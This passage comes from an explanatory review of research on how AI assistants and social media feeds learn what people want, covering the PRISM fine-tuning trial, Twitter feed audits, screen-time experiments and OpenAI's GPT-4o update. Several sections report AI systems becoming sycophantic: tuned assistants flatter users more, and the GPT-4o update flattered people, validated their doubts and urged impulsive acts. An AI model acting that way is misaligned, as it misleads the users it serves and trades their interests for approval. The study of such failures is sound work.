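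The outcomes varied at least as much as when people bargained with each other directly, even though everyone had the same goal and differences in taste should not have affected them. Imas and colleagues attributed 63 percent of the variation to the text of the instructions and about 17 percent to the writers' personal characteristics. Switching to better models made little difference.

The agents had no information about who wrote their instructions, but the writer's gender and personality helped explain how well the agents performed. Demographic differences can therefore affect an agent's performance through the way people write instructions, even if its designer leaves demographics out. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and warn that it could become a new source of inequality. A system that relies only on written instructions would work best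 for people with this skill.

Asking questions might reduce this problem, because an interviewer can raise something like layovers, which a person facing an empty text box may never think to mention. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed the company's employees about belongings they might want to trade, and AI agents then made the deals for them in an office marketplace.

### Can people pick the better agent?

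The agent with the choices predicted better for 46 percent of Ellis and Huang's participants, the agent with the instructions did better for 28 percent, and the two tied for the rest. This split is weak evidence that some people express themselves better by choosing and others by writing, because the two agents disagreed on only about three of the 13 new pairs for a typical person, so luck could easily decide which one came out ahead. If choices had the same slight edge for everyone and the disagreements fell at random, a rough calculation gives a similar split of 47 percent for choices, 31 percent for instructions and 22 percent ties. The link with Allais's patterns is better evidence that people differ in this way.

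Participants also had to decide which of the two agents would act for them. Excluding ties, 56 percent picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than chance. Too much depended on luck for anyone to do very well, but always picking the agent with the choices would have been right about 62 percent of the time.

Participants' expectations were less accurate than their decisions. People who picked the agent that had their instructions expected it to do better, but on average the other agent did better even for them. People who picked the agent that had their choices were right that it did better on average, but they greatly overestimated the difference. Letting users decide which signal an assistant follows gives them control but may not make the assistant more accurate.

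Users may want control for its own sake. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played three bargaining games, each with a different kind of AI help. An adviser suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's own ideas, and a delegate made the decisions. People preferred the adviser, although groups earned the most when the delegate was available. That preference was a mistake if only earnings matter, but someone who thinks she should make her own deals could still endorse it after seeing the results.

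### When instructions and choices conflict

A real assistant usually has both a user's choices and the user's instructions. Ellis and Huang gave one agent both types of information about a participant. When the choices and instructions pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time.

We can estimate how much this matters for accuracy. For Claude, the signals conflicted in 25 percent of cases. Each pair had only two lotteries, so exactly one signal was right each time. If d is the share of conflicts in which the choices were right, their overall lead of three percentage points means that

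0.25 × (d − (1 − d)) = 0.03

which gives d = 0.56. An agent that always followed the choices would therefore be right in 56 percent of conflicts. One that followed the instructions 67 percent of the time, without knowing when they were right, would be right in 48 percent. Over all the lotteries, that costs about two percentage points.

This tendency does little harm with lotteries but could matter more elsewhere. If Ruth chooses short answers in her settings but rates long ones higher, an assistant built on Claude might mostly follow her settings, while one built on GPT might follow her ratings about as often. She would probably not know that her choice of product had decided this. Ellis and Huang suggest that the difference comes from training, since Anthropic uses written principles that put more weight on a user's stated goals. That is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways.

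Which tendency is better depends on why the person's instructions and choices differ, which a prediction score can't show. The instructions deserve more weight if they express a considered aim that she often fails to follow, and the choices deserve more if she wrote the instructions carelessly.

### Four assistants for the same person

In the largest trial with assistants, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 participants from the PRISM dataset in September 2025, almost two years after they had first rated answers. Participants each wrote one opening message and saw replies from four assistants side by side, without knowing which was which. They picked their favorite reply, continued all four conversations for at least two minutes, and then ranked and rated them. They did this four times, once each on a subject of their choice, their values, a controversial topic and their emotional well-being.

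The generic assistant was Llama 3.1, a small open model. The pooled assistant was the same model fine-tuned on all PRISM participants' ratings. A third version also learned a short code for each person from that person's ratings. The fourth assistant had no such training, but its prompt included information about the user.

| Assistant | Favorite first reply | Average length of first reply, in characters | Rating compared with generic (100-point scale) | Weekly price compared with generic |
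|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on the person's own ratings as well | 31.8% | 355 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | 355 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 306 | 0 | 0 |
| Information about the user in the prompt | 17.7% | 262 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The prices are what participants said they would pay for a subscription. Kirk and colleagues used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak bidding method but never sold any subscriptions.

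Training on everyone's ratings produced most of the benefit. Adding a person's own ratings raised that person's rating of the assistant by another 1.5 points. That gain was statistically reliable, but the two tuned assistants did not differ reliably in how often they came first in the final rankings. In the reanalysis of the original PRISM data, personal information also added very little to a good pooled model. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a pooled model may already adapt to people to some extent, because it learns which answers suit which kinds of questions, and different people ask different questions.

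Much of the difference between the assistants came from reply length. For every 100 extra characters, the odds of a participant picking a first reply were 1.57 times as high. The tuned assistants' replies were 49 characters longer than the generic one's, which on its own would raise their odds by about 25 percent. The actual increases were 46 percent with individual tuning and 31 percent with pooled tuning. The prompted assistant's replies were 44 characters shorter, which would lower its odds by 18 percent, close to the 20 percent drop that Kirk and colleagues found. After they adjusted for length, the individually tuned assistant still beat the generic one on all three measures they checked. Longer replies can contain more useful detail, so some of the length effect may reflect quality.

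### Why the prompted assistant did badly

The table does not by itself show that telling a model about its user does harm, because the prompted assistant came in four versions and each participant saw only one. Half of the participants got the small Llama model and half a much larger one. In each half, some prompts listed only demographics, and the others added a profile that GPT-4o had written from the participant's demographics, description of what they wanted, and past conversations and ratings.

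The profile made no detectable difference. Participants rated the assistant 0.9 points lower when it had only their demographics, but the margin of error runs from 3.7 points lower to 1.9 points higher. The two kinds of prompt also did not differ reliably in how often participants picked the assistant's first reply or ranked it first at the end.

The size of the model mattered much more. The larger model's ratings were 6 points lower than the small model's, for reasons that are unclear. Since half of the participants had the larger model, this would lower the average by about 3 points, so the penalty with the small model would be only about half a point, rather than 3.6. The generic assistant also used the small model, so when the model was the same, personal information in the prompt probably did little harm, though it did not help either.

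Kirk and colleagues note that they used small open models and did not try to optimize the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better in the leading models. The trial also can't show that past ratings are better than written wishes, because the profile combined ratings and wishes, no assistant received the wishes alone, and the tuned assistants differed in both how they learned and what data they learned from.

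### What people still agreed with after two years

In 2023, each participant wrote a description of how an AI should behave. When Kirk and colleagues showed people their descriptions again at the end of the trial, 92 percent agreed that the text still represented their preferences. In the meantime, the share who used AI language models every day had risen from 5 percent to 32 percent, so many people were judging their descriptions with far more experience than when they wrote them.

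This is closer to reflective endorsement than most measures in these studies, because people judged a statement after living with the technology it described. But the test is still easy to pass, because many of the statements were requests for qualities few people would reject, such as honesty or politeness, and people may like to seem consistent.

When Kirk and colleagues invited participants to edit the text until it reflected their current preferences, 47 percent changed something, usually only slightly. Some softened an absolute rule or added a condition, such as different behavior for research and for creative writing. The only clear increase was in the share who wanted guidance tailored to them, which rose from 42 to 50 percent. A written instruction can therefore stay useful for years, but an assistant should occasionally show it to the user and ask for corrections.

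### What the ratings taught the assistants

Some of those descriptions asked the AI to be honest and unbiased, but the ratings also rewarded flattery. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. One was sycophancy, which here means excessive agreement and unearned praise. The table shows how much higher the tuned assistants scored than the other two, and how much higher participants rated a conversation for each extra point on a trait, with length and the other traits held constant:

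| Trait | Increase in tuned assistants | Rating gain for each point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | 0.46 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Acting like a friend | 0.63 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The product is a rough estimate of how much each trait added to the tuned assistants' ratings. By this estimate, specific content added twice as much as sycophancy, so fine-tuning mostly gave people something they would probably still want on reflection. It also made the assistants more sycophantic, and a designer who looked only at the ratings would count both changes as improvements.

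Flattery also tended to build up within a conversation. When a participant became more agreeable, the assistant's next reply was usually more sycophantic, and after a more sycophantic reply, the participant was slightly more agreeable. Kirk and colleagues warn that training on quick judgments may produce assistants that serve people badly over months or years, although their trial was too short to measure that. A further analysis could check whether participants who had asked for honesty rewarded flattery less than others did.

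### What typing and simulated users missed

Engagement would not have been a good substitute for the ratings. Participants wrote about as much to the pooled and prompted assistants as to the generic one, although they rated the pooled assistant clearly higher than the generic one and the prompted assistant clearly lower. They wrote slightly more to the individually tuned assistant, by about 13 characters per conversation. The assistant a participant engaged with most was usually not the one she rated or ranked highest, whereas her ratings and her ranking of the same conversations agreed on the top assistant 69 percent of the time. However, Kirk and colleagues had asked participants to talk to every assistant, so they typed partly because they were told to. Engagement may be more informative when people can leave whenever they like.

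Kirk and colleagues also tested whether a model could rank conversations as the user would. They gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics and written descriptions of their values and the AI they wanted, then had it rank that participant's four conversations. It picked the participant's favorite 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from random guessing. Part of that success may come from recognizing replies that most people like. The order of the conversations also strongly influenced the model's rankings. It ranked the conversation it read first as the best 34 percent of the time and the one it read last only 15 percent, while participants showed only a slight preference for one position on the screen.

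### Which methods people accept

Participants rated six ways of personalizing an assistant on how useful it would be, how much control it would leave them and how comfortable they would feel. Kirk and colleagues found that people preferred the methods that use deliberate input, but the other methods varied widely:

| What the assistant learns from | Useful | Leaves me in control | Comfortable | Average |
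|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions the user writes | 77 | 74 | 77 | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | 74 | 70 | 75 | 73 |
| Full chat history | 71 | 58 | 62 | 64 |
| Demographics | 64 | 58 | 60 | 61 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | 56 | 47 | 47 | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements | 41 | 34 | 32 | 36 |

People expected chat history to be almost as useful as their own ratings but to leave them much less control. They did not object strongly to demographics, perhaps because they were asked only about basic facts such as age, gender or education. Participants were judging short descriptions, and might feel differently after months of using an assistant that relied on one of these methods. Still, the best-liked assistant in the trial learned from ratings, which people found nearly as acceptable as written instructions, so a designer who wants both approval and performance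 may not have to give up much of either.

### Guessing motives from behavior

Some researchers try to learn from behavior without simply repeating it, for example by studying how people correct an assistant's work. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had 30 people each edit ten AI-written summaries to suit either children or busy managers. People changed less of the text by the end when the system kept a running list of the preferences it had inferred, but not when it only reused examples of their earlier edits.

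Gröner and Chiou hesitate to call the list a success. Only eight people used that version, and they seemed tired and mostly deleted sentences, so fewer edits may reflect fatigue rather than better drafts. The lists also left out important details. In one case, the system correctly recorded that a user had shortened a summary a great deal, but not by how much, and its later summaries were no shorter. A system that learned from Ruth's cuts to her assistant's answers could make the same mistake.

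A more ambitious approach looks for the reasons behind what people do. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the inversion problem that Kleinberg and colleagues described. The software takes screenshots of a person's computer for several days, and a language model turns them into a list of the person's actions. Another model groups actions that share a theme or seem to conflict, and proposes a motive for each group. It then repeats the process across days to find motives that recur. In one example, a student asks a chatbot to make her paper sound more theoretical, then rejects the result as too pretentious. The system infers that she wants to write faster but keep her own voice.

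Nine people rated the motives inferred about them, along with plainer statements from an earlier system. On a scale from −3 to 3, the inferred motives averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about the person, compared with −0.37 for the plainer statements. The motives scored a little lower for accuracy, at 1.30 compared with 1.72. That difference was not statistically significant, but with only nine people, a real loss of accuracy could easily go undetected.

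In a second test, 12 other people rated actions an agent might take for them. For a student preparing a research presentation, an agent given only the task proposed an outline. An agent also given her inferred motives proposed a practice session with questions her committee might ask, because one of those motives was to use AI to cope with gaps in her knowledge. On a scale from 1 to 7, people gave the agent that had their inferred motives 4.60 for meeting their underlying needs and the other agent 3.84. Both scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

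The study measured what people said about a proposal after seeing it, which comes closer to measuring endorsement than a prediction score does. These responses are still first impressions, since most of the ratings were for proposals, not finished work. People also tend to accept vague personality descriptions as accurate, even when everyone gets the same one. Mixing in some statements about a stranger would show how much this tendency affected the results.

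Zhao and colleagues also describe clear failures. The software observed one student only during her spring break, and she said its conclusions fit who she was that week but not how she saw herself. Another participant often cooked with friends. The software inferred that this competed with his research and treated it as a problem, which made him wonder whether his life was in disarray. He agreed that cooking and research competed for his time but not that anything was wrong.

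The man may have spent those evenings avoiding his work, or he may value his friends more than a few extra hours of research. To choose between these explanations, the system had to make what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, here about how a person ought to spend his time. Zhao and colleagues suggest letting users correct such conclusions and edit the proposed actions. The system could have asked him about the cooking before it tried to protect his research time.

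## Experiments with news and social media feeds

Social media platforms rarely ask users about their preferences. They rank posts mainly by predicting what each person will click, share or linger on, so engagement is the main signal and often becomes the target as well. People also scroll with less thought than they give to choosing between lotteries or rating an answer. This makes feeds useful for comparing kinds of preference, since the same person can linger on a post, say whether she wants more like it, and decide afterward whether it was worth her time.

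### What engagement ranking added to Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited the feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets, with the two lists mixed in random order. They said what emotions each tweet's author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said how the tweet made them feel about their own side and the other side.

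The chronological list is a useful baseline because users choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry people has partly asked for an angry feed, so only the anger beyond that level comes from the ranking. The table shows how the algorithm's list differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations:

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
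| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies | | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about her own side | | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If anger followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the algorithm's list was angrier than a random one from the chronological list about 63 percent of the time. The algorithm's tweets also made readers slightly happier, sadder and more anxious, so the algorithm seems to have favored emotional tweets in general, and angry ones most of all.

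Overall, users wanted the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose slightly more than those in the chronological timeline, but they wanted its political tweets less. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what users said they wanted, and a misleading one for political tweets. Users judged each tweet quickly, which takes more thought than clicking but falls well short of an informed, unhurried judgment.

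### Ranking by what users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on those answers. They gave each of the roughly twenty tweets a person had rated a score of 1 if she wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not want more, and kept the ten with the highest scores. If Ruth wanted more tweets like eight of hers, was indifferent to seven and did not want more like the other five, her new feed would contain the eight and two picked at random from the seven.

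This feed was built from users' own judgments, so it was bound to satisfy them better by that measure. Its other differences from Twitter's ranking are more informative. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, fewer strongly partisan tweets and less political hostility.

The drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's. A feed that follows stated preferences could therefore be more pleasant for users while showing them less of what their opponents think.

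The Facebook audit by Agan and colleagues supported the idea that bias toward one's own race or religion comes from automatic reactions, and that asking people what they want would remove it. Milli and colleagues found the opposite pattern for politics, and suggest that people may favor their political side deliberately. If so, users might not want to hear from their opponents even after more reflection.

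In a variant of the simulation, Milli and colleagues broke ties between tweets with the same score by choosing the less hostile ones instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostility toward the other side without showing readers more tweets from their own. In Ruth's case, the change would affect only the last two places, so she would still get everything she had asked for. The simulation had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. A platform could search millions of posts for civil ones from the other side, which users might welcome.

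The audit took a snapshot of each feed, so it can't show the ranking's effects over the years. If writers learn that angry tweets reach more people and write more of them, the chronological list becomes angrier too, and comparing the lists understates the algorithm's effect. The algorithm also influences whom people follow, which affects the chronological list in the same way. On the other hand, a reader's dislike of the other side may fade soon after she reads a tweet. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months found that the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on how users felt about the two sides.

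### Recommending what people would ideally read

A feed could also aim for what people would like to want. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) showed 898 people 52 posts of news articles and asked about each article, "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" They used the answers to train one model to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

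The main experiment had 6,488 new participants, who never answered those two questions. They only indicated which of 42 posts they were inclined to read now or save for later. From this, the models predicted which of ten other articles each person would most want to read, either actually or ideally. The same choices were used to predict both, so a system doesn't have to ask every user about their ideals to aim for them.

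Each participant received the article that best fit their predicted actual preferences, the article that best fit their predicted ideal preferences, or a random article. Both personalized recommendations beat the random one on every measure. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the models of actual and ideal preferences disagreed. If the three groups were about the same size, the models agreed for roughly 40% of people, so the choice of target often made no difference.

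When the models disagreed, the ideal one tended to pick personal finance tips and the actual one a celebrity paternity scandal. All participants eventually read their article, whether or not they had chosen it, and answered questions on seven-point scales:

| Measure | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
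| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People also said they would pay 19 percent more per month for the service that recommended ideal articles. Nobody had to pay, so that figure may reflect the hypothetical bias that economists have found in other surveys.

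### Is an ideal a judgment or a respectable answer?

Someone may say she would ideally read about personal finance because she has thought about how she wants to spend her time, or because she knows that a sensible person is supposed to prefer finance to gossip. Asking about "actual" and "ideal" preferences side by side makes the second explanation more likely, because the contrast suggests that the answers should differ.

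The measures in the trial don't fully separate these explanations. Feeling "better off" is close in meaning to an ideal, and enjoyment is close to an actual preference, so each method did best on the questions most like the one used to train it. A participant who thinks finance articles are respectable would probably also say that reading one had done her good. She wasn't defending an earlier answer, though, because the researchers hadn't asked about her ideals in the main experiment.

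The ideal recommendations did less well when participants chose what to read. The researchers let them choose between the recommended article and one picked at random from a set of ten, though everyone then read the recommended one regardless. In the ideal group, 60 percent chose the random article, even though the group had on average rated its recommendations as more helpful than the other group rated theirs. Many people evidently valued the recommendation but did not want to read it just then. They may have lacked willpower, or they may not have cared much about the ideal.

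Willingness to use the service again is somewhat better evidence that the ideals were sincere, because it concerns a future decision, participants answered after reading the article, and nothing in the question suggests a respectable answer. The ideal recommendations also did better on this measure, but only by 0.18 points. Enjoyment matters too. A tired person may decide on reflection that she needs an evening of gossip, and a feed that always followed her ideals would recommend the wrong things that evening.

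### Designing a feed for someone else

Kim and colleagues tried to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers by having Americans aged 19 to 24 design a feed for an imaginary user. In a survey, participants first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but they engaged with both about equally.

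In interviews, 20 participants each chose a persona, such as a young activist or a young conservative, and arranged a feed for that person from 15 posts. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by how much engagement they had originally received on Facebook. Participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did and put more trustworthy sources near the top. Most participants were also more satisfied with their own version, and one described the engagement ranking as a "war zone."

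The survey made a gap easy to find because it compared instinctive reactions under time pressure with a careful division of coins. The researchers also left out the four people who had shown no gap, since they wanted to study how people explain the gap. The results are therefore weak evidence of how common such gaps are.

Participants kept about as much political variety as the engagement ranking did, which seems to conflict with the Twitter audit. One likely reason is that they were choosing for someone else. A person can believe that young voters should hear both sides and still skip the other side's posts in her own feed. Asking about an imaginary user may have reduced the pressure to look good, but it also changed the question from what participants wanted to what another person ought to see. The result may also reflect the balanced mix of sources in the 15 posts and the fact that nearly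 a third of the participants were political independents.

Two participants wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but did not know which news sources were reliable, so they produced something close to the engagement ranking. Following their selections would have missed their aim, but a feed that followed their stated value and had information about the sources could have achieved it. Two others deliberately put attention-grabbing posts first because they were acting as a company trying to keep people on its site.

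### Paying to limit oneself

Ideals are more convincing when people give something up or accept a restriction for them. In spring 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. A randomly selected group could set a daily time limit for each app. Changes took effect the next day, so people could not give themselves more time while scrolling. Some could postpone a limit once they reached it, usually after a wait of up to 20 minutes, and others could not postpone it.

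Limits were optional, but 78 percent of the group set ones that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks of the 12-week experiment. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. To measure how much people valued the feature, the researchers had them choose between keeping it for another three weeks and receiving various amounts of money. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep it. The researchers carried out the choices of only a few randomly selected participants, but any choice might have been carried out, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

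This is some of the best evidence that people sincerely want to use feeds less than they do. A person who only wanted to look sensible could have set a limit and removed it a day later. However, the surveys asked participants for their ideal screen time and encouraged them to set matching limits, so Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the feature alone would have had a smaller effect.

### How much use comes from temptation

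Allcott and colleagues attribute 31 percent of their participants' use of these apps to self-control problems. To get there, they needed a model of temptation and habit. In the model, a person planning ahead values x hours of use at u(x). When the time comes, she acts as if its value were

u(x) + γx

where γ is the extra pull of each hour in the moment. If γ is above zero, she uses the apps more than she had planned. Use also builds a habit, which the model represents as a stock, s, that makes further use more appealing:

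next period's s = ρ(s + x)

A ρ closer to 1 means that past use affects her for longer.

To estimate the habit, the researchers paid another randomly selected group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. Because using the apps less had made people want them less, their use stayed below the control group's after the payments stopped, by 19 minutes a day in the first three weeks and 12 minutes a day in the next three.

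The payments can also be used to estimate the strength of temptation in dollars. If $2.50 an hour reduces use by 56 minutes and the limits reduce it by 22, the temptation that the limits removed was equivalent to roughly 22/56 × $2.50, or about $1 an hour. The researchers assumed that the limits removed all of the temptation, which is cautious because any remaining temptation would make the total larger.

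Habit then multiplies the effect. Temptation leads to extra use today, which strengthens the habit and leads to more use later. In simplified form:

total extra use = 22 + h × total extra use

where h is the further use that each extra minute eventually causes. With h at 0.54, the total is 48 minutes a day, which is the model's estimate and 31 percent of average use. The experiment therefore measured a little under half of that figure directly, and the rest depends on the model. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on assumptions about how use responds to price and how habits fade.

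Participants also varied widely around the average. In a later policy brief with the same title, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. About 42 percent had said at the start that they did not want to change their phone use. A daily limit for everyone would restrict many people who are content with their habits, so a personalized system would have to find out who wants one. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song also note that short videos have become much more popular since 2020, which may have changed these figures.

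"Self-control problem" here means any use beyond what people would have chosen in advance. This definition treats the earlier plan as the standard, but Bernheim and Rangel pointed out that choices alone can't justify doing so. Participants' later reports give that standard some support. Both the limits and the payments brought people's use closer to what they called ideal, and people less often lost sleep because of their phones or used them longer than intended. The group that received payments also reported slightly higher well-being, mainly because they could concentrate better, but neither group became detectably happier.

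The study shows how much people want to use these apps, but not what they want to see there. A time limit blocks messages from friends as well as pointless videos. Allcott and colleagues suggest a way to tell which features exploit a lack of self-control. If a feature makes people want to restrict their future use, it probably does, but if it makes them want to allow themselves more time in the future, it is probably just entertaining.

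### Letting users rank a feed by their values

Several research groups have built feeds that users can adjust by describing what matters to them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 19 Schwartz values that Poole and Jahanbakhsh later applied to assistants. A language model rates how strongly a post supports each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1, and the post's score is the weighted sum of its ratings.

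Suppose Ruth sets the weight on caring to 1, on reputation to −0.5 and on everything else to 0. A post thanking a neighbor might rate 5 for caring and 1 for reputation, so it scores 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. A post boasting about a donation might rate 2 for caring and 6 for reputation, so it scores 2 − 3 = −1. The thank-you post moves toward the top of her feed and the boast toward the bottom.

In the first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own Twitter feed. One was in Twitter's order, and the other put posts expressing one of the person's top values from a questionnaire first. Participants identified the value-ranked feed 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a second experiment, 250 people chose how much weight to give each value. They recognized the resulting feed 73 percent of the time when they had changed one value, but 62 percent when they had changed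 several.

These results show that the controls had a visible effect, but not that anyone liked the new feed better, because the researchers asked people which feed matched the chosen values, not which one they preferred. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also found almost no relationship between the order of the value-ranked feeds and Twitter's order. They took this as a sign that Twitter's ranking doesn't reflect users' values, but a shuffled feed would also be unrelated to Twitter's order. Twitter's algorithm had also already selected every post in both versions, so users may never have seen some of what they wanted.

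A values questionnaire may not be enough to set up a feed by itself. Among the 47 people who could adjust all 19 values, the weights they set matched their questionnaire scores only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.39. This makes sense because people don't always want to read about the things they value. Someone who cares deeply about her personal security, for example, may not want a feed full of stories about burglaries.

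Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, offered a much longer list of 78 values, drawn from six earlier lists. They also built a browser extension that reorders a person's feed on X (formerly Twitter) within seconds. Of the 12 people they interviewed, 10 preferred the full list to a shorter one. However, everyone tried the shorter list first, so some may have preferred the full list because they already knew how to use the tool by then.

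In an experiment with 257 people, the list of values participants could choose from affected what they said they valued. Participants who had only the short list containing equality gave it an average weight of 0.50. Those who had all 78 values gave it 0.07, possibly because they could choose more specific ones, such as tolerance or compassion. A designer who used only the short list would have concluded that users care a lot about equality in their feeds.

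Many of the popular choices were things that almost everyone wants, such as more knowledge, usefulness and wisdom, and less spam. A platform could act on those wishes for all its users without personalization. The less popular values are a better reason for individual controls, since participants used even the least popular of the 78 nearly a third of the time.

People can find it easier to adjust a feed after they see what their settings do. One of Kolluri and colleagues' interviewees noticed a lot of political posts after her first attempt, wondered which of her values had caused them, and changed her settings. An interview can prompt similar thinking beforehand. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants approved of 56 percent of the posts in a feed based on an interview about what they wanted, and disapproved of 22 percent. In the baseline feed, they approved of 50 percent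 and disapproved of 28 percent.

The interview also seems to have changed how people judged the feeds. Participants who were interviewed rated every feed, including the baseline, lower than those who were not. The researchers suggest that the questions may have made the interviewed participants think harder about what they wanted. If so, an interview could bring a feed closer to what a person wants on reflection while lowering her satisfaction scores, and a company that tracked only those scores would remove the interview.

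### When feeds run for weeks or months

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, but a few have changed real feeds for longer. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, a ten-day trial reranked the feeds of 1,256 X users, moving posts up or down if they expressed hostility toward political opponents or opposition to democracy. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that the reranking shifted people's feelings about the other party by two points on a 100-point scale. The Twitter audit measured only how people felt right after reading each tweet, so the trial is better evidence that ranking can affect attitudes for at least several days.

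Users may not enjoy a feed that improves their attitudes. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes a six-month experiment in which new rankings reduced hostility between the parties but seemed to make users' experience slightly worse. One explanation the paper offers is that news about the other side can be unpleasant to read. The researchers chose the goal, so a user might endorse it after hearing the reasons or object to someone else managing her opinions.

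*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a campaign for digital well-being appears to have backfired because the recommender kept learning. Suppose an app interrupts Ruth's comedy clips with gardening videos to encourage her to take a break. She watches them, the algorithm learns that she likes gardening, and she spends longer on the app than before. Her viewing record wouldn't show whether she regretted the extra time or was glad to have found the videos.

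## Observations of deployed systems

Companies that run assistants and feeds can see how hundreds of millions of people use them, far more people than any experiment covers. Some have published what they learned, mostly about their own products. The evidence comes from randomized tests on live users and from logs, but usually only the tests can show what a change caused.

### Whose answers each signal changes

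Users of ChatGPT can write custom instructions about how it should behave. Its developer also trains its models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from spring 2025. A longer follow-up, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also mentions a memory of the user and describes the tests that a small number of users take part in before a launch. These signals affect different people:

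| Signal | Type | Whose answers it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | Stated values | The user's own |
| Memory | Can mix statements and inferences | The user's own |
| Thumbs ratings | Choice data | Everyone's, through training |
| Side-by-side comparisons in tests | Choice data | Everyone's, through decisions about what to launch |
| Usage patterns in tests | Engagement | Everyone's, through the same decisions |

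If Ruth used ChatGPT, her request for short answers would apply to her own assistant. Her high ratings for long answers would be pooled with other users' ratings. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so she would have almost no influence on the default length. In a product built this way, much of the personalization comes from stated values, while ratings mostly help determine what everyone gets.

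OpenAI did not explain in either post which signal prevails when two conflict. The closest evidence is Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, where the prevailing signal depended on the model. OpenAI also did not list demographics among the signals, but the posts concern one faulty update and are not a full account of how ChatGPT personalizes.

### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company saw the problem by Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

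OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple example shows how that can happen. Say an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on the ratings signal, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the ratings signal has weight w, the totals are

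honest answer = 8 + 5w

flattering answer = 6 + 9w

The honest answer scores higher than the flattering one when w, the weight on the ratings, is below 0.5, and lower when w is above 0.5. The same ratings can therefore be a useful correction at a low weight but do harm at a higher one.

OpenAI attributed the problem only partly to the ratings. The update also added newer data and changed how the model used memory, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general. This was the company's early assessment of its own update. Because OpenAI released all the changes together, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

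User approval also influenced the decision to launch. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because the users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI had trained the model partly on people's immediate approval, so judging it by similar reactions was unlikely to reveal a flaw that people enjoy. The company later called the launch a mistake. It promised to block future launches over behavior problems even when user tests look good, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

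### Training on hearts
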